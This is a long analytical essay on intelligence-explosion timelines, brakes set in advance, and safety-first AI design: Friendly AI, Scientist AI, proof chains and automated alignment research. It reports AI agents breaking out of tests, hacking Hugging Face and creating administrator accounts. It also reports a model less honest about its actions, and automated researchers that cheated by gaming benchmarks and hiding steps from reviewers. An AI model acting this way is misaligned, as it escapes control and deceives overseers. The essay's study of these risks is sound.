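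The events of 2026 give LeCun some support. Hugging Face used language models to detect the attack and to analyse the log in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safety rules could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. Defenders can prepare by choosing and testing a suitable model before an attack.

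OpenAI also used its models to search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, which cost more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the search goes back to November 2025. By October, the company had informed more than 100 organisations.

Institutions can also learn from failure. OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they should not. Kwon said this allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than 84 days, but OpenAI improved only after the earlier failures, which did limited damage.

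AI helps most with detection and with finding the cause. In the Medicare case, instant detection would have saved 54 of the 89 days, but OpenAI would still have had to decide when to tell the government. Letting AI systems make such decisions would also save time, but people would then be relying on AI to decide when to stop AI, which is the kind of loss of human involvement that worries AI Impacts.

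### Brakes set in advance

People can act quickly in an emergency and still have a part in the decision if they make it beforehand. They choose a warning sign and a response while they have time to think, and a machine carries out the response when the sign appears.

Financial exchanges already use brakes of this kind. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply within minutes. According to the US regulators' *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a heavily traded futures contract linked to the S&P 500 share index lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes. An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover.

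The pause worked before anyone knew why the price was falling, and regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation. A brake can therefore remove the slowest parts of OpenAI's and the Australian government's responses, which were understanding the problem and deciding what to do.

However, the pause covered only one contract. Many individual shares kept falling after it, and some briefly sold for a cent. A separate halt for the whole stock market did not trigger because it required a larger fall. Regulators later added automatic halts for individual shares.

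A brake needs a signal that people already recognise as a sign of trouble. The exchange used the price, which it could measure continuously. For AI agents, unauthorised internet access during a test would be a good signal. If OpenAI had stopped all such tests when staff saw this access around 26 May, it would have done so more than six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. There would also have been some false alarms, each of which would have delayed OpenAI's research.

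Rapid progress in AI is much harder to measure than a falling price. METR spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's records and still could not measure the speed-up precisely. If AI advanced ten times faster, an 11-week study would span about two years of progress at the old pace. Proposed speed limits on AI development would therefore need a quicker measure, or a threshold low enough to allow for the delay.

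A brake also works only if the system cannot defeat it. Traders cannot buy or sell on an exchange that has stopped matching orders. AI agents may have more ways around a brake, since OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on the company's own systems. OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that AI models may attack the controls, and to use several independent controls so that one failure does not disable the rest. An off switch on the developer's chips would not stop copies already running elsewhere.

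Finally, an automatic stop has to last long enough for people to respond. Five seconds was enough in 2010 because buyers were already watching the market and could return almost at once. After an automatic stop in AI training, people would still have to find out what had gone wrong. In 2026, that took OpenAI about eight weeks after its staff first noticed a problem.

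## Why would a short response time favour safety before capability?

Engineers have made most technologies safe by trial and error. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in 1952. In early 1954 two Comets broke apart in flight, and the British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate. Engineers put a fuselage in a water tank, repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate thousands of flights, and found that the metal cracked from fatigue. A redesigned Comet entered service in 1958.

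The method worked because the crashes left other people able to investigate. The failure was obvious, engineers could find its cause, and airlines could ground the remaining aircraft. The Comet also stayed the same during the four years the repair took, whereas an AI system helping to build its own successors would keep changing.

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argues that people learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters such as Chernobyl because such events happened many times. Bostrom called a disaster terminal, rather than endurable, if it kills its victims or permanently ruins their prospects. Trial and error cannot work against a terminal disaster that strikes all of humanity, because nobody can apply the lesson afterwards. It can also fail when events move quickly, because a fault that people could easily have corrected in a year may become irreversible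 if they have only a month.

### When trial and error works

Trial and error works if people can respond before capability outgrows the safety margin. If the margin is N doublings of capability and each doubling takes D months, people have N × D months to respond.

Suppose capability can double four times before the harm from a fault becomes irreversible, and people need six months to notice the fault, find its cause and correct it. They have 48 months if capability doubles every 12 months, but only four if it doubles every month, which is two months too few. They have just enough time if it doubles every month and a half. Six months is only an illustration, but it isn't pessimistic, since OpenAI took 78 days just to stop its own agents in 2026, and laws take years.

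First attempts at a repair often fail, so the number of attempts that fit into the available time also matters. The table assumes that each attempt takes six months and has a 50% chance of working, regardless of how earlier attempts went (arithmetic).

| Doubling time | Time to act | Complete attempts | Chance that none works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 48 months | 8 | 0.4% |
| 4.5 months | 18 months | 3 | 12.5% |
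| 2 months | 8 months | 1 | 50% |
| 1 month | 4 months | 0 | 100% |

This calculation needs only four doublings, a 16-fold increase, and growth could stop for good after the fourth. It doesn't require unlimited growth or a takeoff within hours, so Thorstad's doubts about whether an explosion could last matter little here. Even a loop that is slowing down may be too fast. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the first four take about 200 days, which leaves time for a single attempt. If the doublings get shorter instead, people have less time than the first one suggests. For example, if the first takes two months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, people have five and a half months instead of eight.

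The weak point is that nobody has measured the margin for AI. It probably differs from flaw to flaw, and for many flaws it never runs out, because the harm never becomes irreversible. It can also be shorter in practice than in theory, because capability rises in steps. At ten times today's pace, with three months between systems, each step would be more than six doublings. A developer could then skip a margin of four doublings without ever running a system in which the flaw was both visible and still correctable.

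### Four remedies

If people would take too long to respond to a flaw in an AI, they have four options: respond faster, detect the flaw earlier, slow the AI's growth, or remove the flaw beforehand. Putting safety before capability is the last option.

A faster response helps directly. If people needed two months to respond instead of six, monthly doublings would leave them two attempts. Brakes set in advance can save time, but rushed decisions may be worse. Forethought's MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis at ten times its real speed, so 13 days become 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a different and far riskier course.

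Finding the flaw earlier, in a weaker system, widens the margin, but the time gained depends on how fast capability grows. One extra doubling of margin gives people another year if capability doubles yearly, but only another month if it doubles monthly. At the monthly pace, to have six months instead of four, testers would have to find the flaw in a system a quarter as capable as the one where they first find it now.

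Slower growth makes each doubling in the margin take longer. Ord lists several ways to slow growth, including limits on monthly capability gains, compulsory pauses at set levels, and bans on some approaches to self-improvement. But a badly designed pause could backfire. If companies stop training large models while chips and algorithms keep improving, capability may leap when the pause ends, and the doublings people hoped to slow could arrive almost together. Slowing down also requires rivals to do the same, or at least not to catch up.

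These measures work better together than alone. Suppose people cut the time each response takes to three months, find the flaw one doubling earlier and stretch the doubling time from one month to a month and a half. That gives them seven and a half months, enough for two attempts, where before they had time for none. So the case for removing a flaw beforehand depends on what kind of flaw it is, and a short response time alone does not prove that developers must remove every one.

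### Reasons to remove the flaw beforehand

Some harm is irreversible, so even one failure is unacceptable. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could not safely find out by trying, so they did the calculations first and concluded that it would not. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because people have to act on what they know at the time.

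Calculations can also be wrong. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion (Nielsen, 2026, *Which Future?*). The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. The designers could correct the theory afterwards because the damage, though severe, was local. Safety before capability needs the equivalent of the 1945 calculation, but people understand large neural networks less well than the physicists of 1954 understood bombs.

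The risk of irreversible harm justifies the rule only for flaws that could plausibly lead to such harm. If the rule also forbade faults as limited as the 2026 intrusions by OpenAI's agents, developers could not learn by trial and error.

A stronger reason is that some flaws may stay hidden until the system is powerful. In Yudkowsky's example, a system that values smiling faces behaves well until it is too powerful to correct, so its safety margin is zero. A longer doubling time would not help, because people cannot respond to a flaw before it shows. The only remedy is to remove the flaw beforehand.

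The same feature makes the remedy hard to apply, since developers would have to remove something they cannot see. Passing safety tests is only weak evidence that a system is safe. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk would pass five such tests in a row only about once in 3,000 tries. But a system with a 20% risk would pass all five a third of the time, and one with a 10% risk 59% of the time (calculated here), so five passes hardly distinguish a 20% risk from a 10% risk. The model assumes that the system does not recognise the test and behave well on purpose.

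Developers can safely test an AI system only where its failure would be harmless, but they need it to be safe where failure would cause harm. This gap exists however slowly AI develops. It does not by itself make failure likely, since car crash tests have a similar gap and their results usually carry over to real roads. The gap becomes a problem when the difference between the two situations changes the behaviour being tested. A car has no goals that could cause such a change, but an AI system that has a goal its developers would not allow might act differently once it could succeed, so the test would miss the behaviour it was meant to catch.

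Recursive self-improvement is another reason to put safety before capability. Ord points out that it could let a single unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with its developers', deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it. Ordinary mistakes could also accumulate. If each generation had a 95% chance of preserving what the developers intended, the chance of getting through ten generations would be about 60%. At 99% per generation, it would be about 90%.

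These figures assume that nobody repairs an inherited fault. Developers can keep tests that the AI system did not write, train each new model on data they have checked, or have independently built systems inspect each other's work. If such checks caught half of the errors in the first case, the chance of getting through ten generations would rise to 78%. A good first system could also help its developers find faults they would have missed. The first system's influence on its successors is therefore a reason to care most about the systems that start the loop, but their mistakes need not be permanent. People can make fewer of these checks when they have less time between generations.

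### Learning from capable systems

Safety researchers may not be able to do much of this work in advance, because they need capable systems to study. Until such a system exists, they can only study weaker ones and develop methods that they hope will carry over. Bostrom (2026) expects a "safety windfall" once the capable system is available. Researchers could then examine it under controlled conditions, raise its capabilities slowly and use it to help with the safety work.

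He divides the period after that point into phases. Safety improves very quickly for some weeks or months, then still quickly for perhaps a year. Progress then returns to about its earlier pace for several years and finally becomes very slow, because researchers solve the easier problems first. A pause is therefore most useful just after a developer has built the system and before it deploys the system widely. A pause years earlier would delay everything and teach researchers less. It might also convince the public that pausing is pointless, and people might then refuse to pause when it would help.

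This is a good argument against stopping AI research until somebody has solved safety in theory, but a weaker one against safety before capability, which lets developers build and study one level of capability before they go on to the next. Bostrom's advice to move quickly and then pause amounts to following that rule only at the final step.

The windfall also depends on two conditions that a fast explosion would make harder to meet. Developers have to stop using the new system to build its successor while they study it. If they continue, and capability doubles monthly, a three-month study will describe a system three doublings behind the newest one. They must also be able to keep the system without suffering the harm they want to prevent. Bostrom's model places the danger at launch, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

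A related objection is that people may have years to practise on AI systems of intermediate ability before any system becomes dangerous. *Toby Ord on Where AGI Timelines Go Wrong* summarises Ord's view that gradual progress would also help politically. People now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI could be dangerous, but closer to the threshold they could look at what existing systems do. He thinks this might make an agreement between the United States and China possible.

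If capability doubles only once a year, this objection holds for every flaw that appears early. People would have 48 months in the example above, and each intermediate system would serve as a trial. But an intelligence explosion would shorten these intermediate stages first. People who decide today to rely on practice are assuming a doubling time they will not know until the acceleration is under way. Under a flexible version of the rule, people can learn from practice for as long as it lasts and require more evidence beforehand as the doubling time falls.

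### Changing the order of inventions

Safety can come before capability without stopping any technology. In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He thought people probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but if the banned technology can copy itself in the wild, a single breach could destroy humanity. People have some influence over how fast different technologies arrive, and so over which comes first. In biology, for example, they can promote vaccines, drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

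When Bostrom applied this idea to AI, he counted superintelligence among the technologies worth having early. He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help with other dangers, for instance by shortening the period in which tiny self-copying machines exist but defences against them do not. But the date still matters, because the danger will be smaller later if safety research makes progress in the meantime.

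Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt applied the idea within AI in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They propose to speed up three groups of applications:

- tools that help people understand what is happening, such as AI forecasting and fact-checking
- tools that help people cooperate, such as automated negotiation and ways to verify treaties
- tools against particular dangers, such as automated safety research, stronger information security and systems that watch for new pathogens

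Developers could bring these forward by collecting specialised training data, designing good measures of success, building the software that connects a model to the task, reserving computing power, and removing obstacles to adoption. Most speed-ups would be small, sometimes only weeks or months, but a few months could change the order in which two capabilities arrive. If a screening tool would otherwise appear two months after AI makes pathogens easier to design, bringing it forward by three months would make it available a month before that happens. During an explosion, a month might matter as much as a year does now.

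In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) prefer speeding up good uses of AI to slowing bad ones. One organisation can build a useful tool without anyone else's consent, and few people object to it. Slowing a bad use is much harder, because when one developer or investor holds back, another may step in.

The proposal has weaknesses that its proponents partly concede. The market may soon supply the same tools, or a new generation of AI may make them obsolete. Cooperation tools could help a small group seize and keep power. Work on protective AI might also speed up AI in general and bring the danger sooner. Proponents answer that a negotiation tool has little effect on core AI research, and that where the effect is larger, people should weigh it against the benefit. That is reasonable for negotiation, but the comparison is much harder for automated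 safety research, which they describe as potentially decisive, because a system that can do research on AI safety can probably do research on AI capabilities too.

Protective tools can shorten the response time, reveal flaws sooner or help to remove them. They cannot guarantee that the response time will be shorter than the margin, because the same progress that improves the tools also makes each doubling faster. But they can improve the odds when nobody can enforce a delay.

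### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases and ageing that a safe superintelligence might learn to treat. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without it. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x must be below 97%. This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the launch would raise life expectancy only if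 the risk were below 33%.

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so the more useful question is how long to wait. Waiting gives safety research time to reduce the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. The table follows Bostrom's formula, which counts all years of life equally (arithmetic).

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
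|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 7 months | Wait 8 months |
| 20% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 1.7 years |
| 80% | Wait 14 years | Wait 14 years | Wait 4.6 years | Wait 1.9 years |

The yearly reductions are proportional, so a fall of 10% takes a risk of 20% down to 18%. Long waits make sense when the risk is high and safety research makes slow but steady progress. Shorter waits make sense when the research is so fast that it is soon finished, or so ineffective that waiting gains little. Bostrom finds that valuing the near future more than the distant future usually lengthens the wait, while expecting a much better quality of life after the launch shortens it.

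The table does not show how much risk remains at the end of the wait. In the model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would save fewer lives, on average, than would be lost to ordinary deaths during that year. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the chance that launching kills everyone is still about 19% at that point.

Part of this tolerance comes from a simplification. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom assumes that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. That would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but the real rate of 170,000 a day amounts to 62 million. Most people will die decades from now, so fewer would die during a short delay than the model implies. With the real death rate, the launch would come when the risk had fallen to about 6% instead of 19% (arithmetic).

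The larger omission, which is deliberate, is that Bostrom counts only people alive now. If future generations matter as well, extinction would be a far greater loss than 8 billion lives, and a delay that makes it slightly less likely can be very valuable. His earlier work found that, on such a view, even very long delays could be justified if they reduced the probability of extinction. In the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he emphasises that finding the best date, all things considered, would require taking other important factors into account. The paper has drawn strong criticism nonetheless. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

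Even if we count only people alive today, a short delay would do little harm compared with the danger that the safety-first argument describes. In the example with monthly doublings, people needed two more months. About 10 million people die in two months, or 0.13% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths from its first day, which is a generous assumption, the delay would save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.13 percentage points. A delay of 20 years, or one that produced no safety progress, would be much harder to justify in this way. The deaths that occur during a delay are therefore a strong argument against an indefinite halt, but only a weak one against a pause of months that developers use well.

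### Could safety work make the failure worse?

Three philosophers defend the opposite conclusion, that safety work may itself be dangerous. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher before it happens, so a kind onlooker would refuse. They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

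1. A safety failure will certainly happen at some point. They suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that AI can be expected to reach before it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

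The argument applies to AI safety but not to safety in general, because a safer AI system may encourage its developers to build a more powerful one. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous later.

One reply is that failure isn't certain, because safety measures might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues think this unlikely, because every measure depends on fallible people and devices, and because near-perfect safety requires precision while causing harm does not. They compare it with darts, where a player who can hit the bullseye may find it more than ten times as hard to hit the innermost tenth of it. Even if AI improved safety and increased danger equally, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance, and later lapses would do more harm.

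Cappelen and colleagues' points make failure plausible, but their argument works only if failure is close to certain. Suppose an early failure is certain without safety work, and a failure after safety work would do ten times as much harm. The safety work is still worthwhile if it brings the probability of failure below one in ten. They would answer that the harm might grow without limit, so no achievable level of safety would be enough. But that would be a stronger argument for not building such systems than for building them carelessly.

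Another reply is that an early, small accident is useful if people learn from it and produce better designs. Cappelen and colleagues respond that the same reasoning then applies again, because the lessons from one fall help the climber get higher before the next. But this also undermines their advice to withhold the chalk, since a fall from four feet protects the climber only if she then stops climbing. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work, added safeguards and carried on. If developers respond to small failures in this way, neglecting safety does not prevent a larger failure later.

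The strongest objection to the third premise is that safety measures affect the climb in different ways. Chalk helps the climber go higher whether or not it is safe to do so. A rule that she may not pass a certain height until someone has fixed a rope there holds her back until the climb is safer. Cappelen and colleagues concede something close to this when they discuss handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and also give the climber something to grab if she does fall. Safety before capability works like the rope rule, so their argument does not apply to it as long as developers obey it. The argument would apply to a developer that announced the rule, relaxed its standards whenever a rival got ahead and used its reputation for safety to build more powerful systems.

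Their argument does identify a real danger in safety work that makes AI look safer than it is. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, similarly warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the overall risk, because people who care mainly about their own survival should rationally accept larger gambles than would be good for humanity. A cheap technique that cuts the danger from 40% to 20% could lead such a developer to launch a system it would otherwise have held back.

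Repairs can also hide warning signs. Suppose a flaw would first become visible four doublings of capability before its harm became irreversible. Developers notice the bad behaviour and train the system to stop it, but the cause remains, and the behaviour returns only when the system is eight times as capable. Only one doubling is then left before the harm is irreversible. If capability doubled every month, people would have a month to act, and they would probably spend part of it believing they had already fixed the problem.

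## What would count as non-harmful AI, and can it be built first?

Developers can put safety before capability only if they know what kind of system counts as safe. People in this debate have proposed at least four approaches. Yudkowsky wanted an AI with good goals that stay good as it improves itself. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes one that answers questions but pursues no goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro suggested that people prove each system safe before it helps build the next. A leading proposal today is to have moderately capable systems do the safety research for their successors. These approaches differ in how much of the safety work people have to finish before an intelligence explosion begins.

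### Friendly AI

Friendly AI would prevent harm through the system's goals. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to get around any limits people set, but one whose goal was people's good would have no reason to harm them. It would also try to keep that goal, because it would judge any change to itself by its current goals. His example is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. A Friendly AI would likewise refuse to build a successor with worse goals.

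An AI would protect a bad goal, such as making pictures of smiling faces, just as carefully as a good one, so developers would have to get its goals right at the start.

Nobody has built a Friendly AI, and the theory has unsolved problems. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an AI that builds a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely. The successor will act on its own proofs, so the first AI has to establish that whatever the successor proves is true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. The AI could therefore approve only a successor that reasons with weaker rules, and that successor could approve only a still weaker one. An AI could avoid this problem by accepting strong evidence instead of proof, as people do, but then each new generation would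 add some chance of error.

Experience with current models also suggests that good behaviour does not automatically carry over from one version to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. This does not test Yudkowsky's idea directly, because people, not the earlier model, trained the new one.

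Good goals might not be enough either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed an approach in which people would give up some control. A Friendly AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and then act on that. Developers would not have to list every human value, but they would have to trust the AI's conclusions. Nobody knows how to train a system to work out what people would want and act on it reliably.

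If it worked, Friendly AI would suit a fast explosion better than the other approaches, because the AI would ensure its successors were harmless and people would not have to check each round of improvement. But developers would have to finish all the work beforehand, and they have no method for doing it. A slower explosion would give them time to correct the AI's goals, if the AI let them.

### Scientist AI

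*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, proposes a Scientist AI designed to have no goals. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses these theories to answer questions. If someone asked whether a compound was toxic, it would only give a probability. Without goals, it would have no reason to deceive people or to stop them from switching it off.

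Even a system that only makes predictions could learn to influence the world if developers reward it whenever its forecasts come true. For example, if it predicts that a bank will fail, customers may rush to withdraw their money and make the bank fail, which earns the system a better score. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a training objective that does not depend on the system's effects on the world. They also suggest asking the system counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody saw its answer, so that it gains nothing from influencing people.

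They foresee three uses for a Scientist AI. It could help human scientists, check other AI systems' actions before they happen, and help people build smarter AI. They think this last task is particularly dangerous to give to agents.

The paper proposes a design and a research plan, and Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea. The paper does not test a Scientist AI as capable as the leading models, so it cannot show how well the design would compete with agents at research.

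Users could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly asks it which of several actions is most likely to achieve a goal, carries out that action and reports the result. The Scientist AI would still only answer questions, but the combined system would pursue the user's goal, and better predictions would make that system a more capable agent. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz raises a similar doubt about OpenAI's hope that AI can remain a "mere tool".

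Developers could make it harder to turn the system into an agent by controlling who uses it and having it refuse questions whose answers would probably lead to harm. These protections would fail if someone stole the system or if a developer chose to build the agent. Such an agent would be less dangerous in one respect, because people could read the program that contains its goal. The main risk would then be misuse, not an AI with hidden goals of its own.

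A Scientist AI that helped with AI research would also slow an intelligence explosion, because people would have to carry out its suggestions. That would give them more time to notice problems, but it would also give developers a reason to automate the remaining steps. Scientist AI would therefore be useful as a research tool only if the explosion were fairly slow. It could still check other AI agents during a fast explosion, since it could approve or block their actions without waiting for people, but only if it improved as quickly as they did.

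### A chain of proofs

Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, compares developing AI to building a stone arch. An arch is stable only once it is finished, so ancient builders used a wooden frame to hold up the stones until then. Omohundro proposes starting with limited AI systems that people can prove to be safe. These would help design more powerful systems with fewer limits and prove that those are safe too. If the first system is safe and every safe system produces only safe successors, the whole chain is safe.

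*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes what such a proof would require:

- a **world model**, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a **safety specification**, which defines the effects that people want to rule out or require
- a **verifier**, which checks that the system meets the specification in the world model and provides a quantitative guarantee

For a lift, the world model would describe the positions of the car and doors and how the motors respond to commands. The specification might require that the doors never open between floors. The verifier would check that no sequence of button presses could make the controller break this rule.

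Proofs of this kind already work for some ordinary software. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools. It assumed that the processor worked as described. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that reads secret data by exploiting how processors predict what a program will do next. A proof about the program alone cannot rule out such an attack.

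Large neural networks are harder to verify because nobody wrote their billions of parameters to fit a specification. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) expect advanced AI to solve this problem soon by working out what networks have learned and automating the proofs. They consider provable safety the only way to guarantee control over artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.

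But people would still have to decide what to prove, even with more powerful proof tools. They can specify that a program sends no data to addresses outside an approved list, or that a DNA-making machine rejects certain sequences, because a computer can check these conditions. To prove that a new medicine will not cause serious harm, they would need an accurate model of the human body. To prove that an AI's economic advice will not harm society, they would need a model of society and an agreed definition of harm.

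*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* only requires a world model to cover the effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate uncertain ones. Overestimating works for a lift, where engineers can assume the car is slightly heavier than it really is. In the open world, almost any action could contribute to serious harm somewhere, so a verifier that took every possibility into account might reject every action.

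A mistaken world model can also make a strong guarantee nearly worthless. Suppose a proof puts the risk of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The real risk could then be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 times the figure in the proof.

Supporters have responded by accepting weaker guarantees or by proving less. ARIA, a British government research agency, at first limited part of its Safeguarded AI programme to methods that give a firm upper bound on risk. It later also accepted estimates that only approach the right answer as the computer does more work. These estimates are easier to produce, but nobody can tell from the guarantee how wrong one is when they use it.

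*Provably safe AI*, an online discussion of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, includes a defence of the narrower approach. Secure hardware that checks proofs before it allows an action could force even powerful AI systems to obey rules people have chosen. People would not have to trust an AI that wrote a proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. But they would still have to choose the right rules and replace a great deal of hardware and software. In *Formal methods for AI safety* (2015), Omohundro called the world's technological infrastructure "woefully buggy, insecure, and sloppy".

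Computers could check finished proofs quickly enough for a fast explosion. But people need time, and often experiments, to define what each new system must not do and to make sure the world model matches reality. Omohundro's full chain therefore requires a slow explosion. Narrow rules could still hold in a fast one if the secure hardware were already in place.

### AI that does the safety research

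Some developers hope to automate this slow work as well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical plan. Developers build agents that can run safety experiments. The developers also confirm that these agents are not secretly pursuing their own goals. The agents then help show that the next generation is safe, and that generation takes over more of the research. Once AI systems are better than people at all the relevant work, people hand over the main responsibility to them.

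This approach is attractive because safety research could speed up along with the rest of AI research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines how alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, can keep up now that models help develop their successors. Anthropic has since carried out a larger test.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to work on. The problems included deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, revealing private information and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how people measure success instead of doing what they want. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one on a small model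 for about 30 minutes. They then used the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks (standard tests) to choose what to try next.

Several rules made it harder to get a good score without solving the problem. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. A method did not count if it made the trained model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The scoring also required progress on every benchmark. A method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks but none of it on a third would score zero, even though the simple average is 60%.

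Anthropic reports that the agents made progress on all ten problems, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, so in the worst case almost three-quarters of it remained. The top-scoring method for each problem also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, since each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal but could not test and revise it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it probably benefited from luck. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, and starting them with a human idea did not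 improve their results.

Monitoring found 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 proposed methods. In most of them, agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Others imitated the test in their training data or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from cheating. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cases because Claude's written reasoning still tends to reveal plans to cheat, but warns that future models' reasoning may not.

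A further test came closer to what the plan requires. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Opus was only slightly more capable, scoring 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index to Sonnet's 156. Sonnet had also spent those 60 hours optimising for the same kind of audit that measured its success. The result is encouraging for small steps between generations, but it is only weak evidence about large ones.

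### From known tests to the next level

A model can pass every test for known problems and still be unsafe when it becomes more capable, because new abilities make new kinds of failure possible. A fault that appears on the third day of a task will not show up in a model that can work for only an hour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model designed for long tasks, it failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited use. It could learn from the failures only because it could see them and stop the model.

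Rare faults are also easy to miss. If a fault appears once in 10,000 tasks, testers who run 1,000 tasks will miss it about nine times out of ten. If users then give the model a million tasks a day, the fault will appear about 100 times a day.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that automated research could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if no AI tried to sabotage it. Researchers can measure whether a training method improves a benchmark score, but judging what that score means for a more powerful system is much harder, and people may consistently get it wrong. If developers train AI researchers to produce work that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people do not notice. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI researchers may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as giving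 a file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for hidden goals.

They also worry about how researchers combine evidence. In Bostrom's model, a system with an 80% risk of catastrophe would almost never pass five safety tests if the results were independent. If all five tests relied on the same mistaken assumption, the system could pass them all one time in five. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share mistakes because they have the same training.

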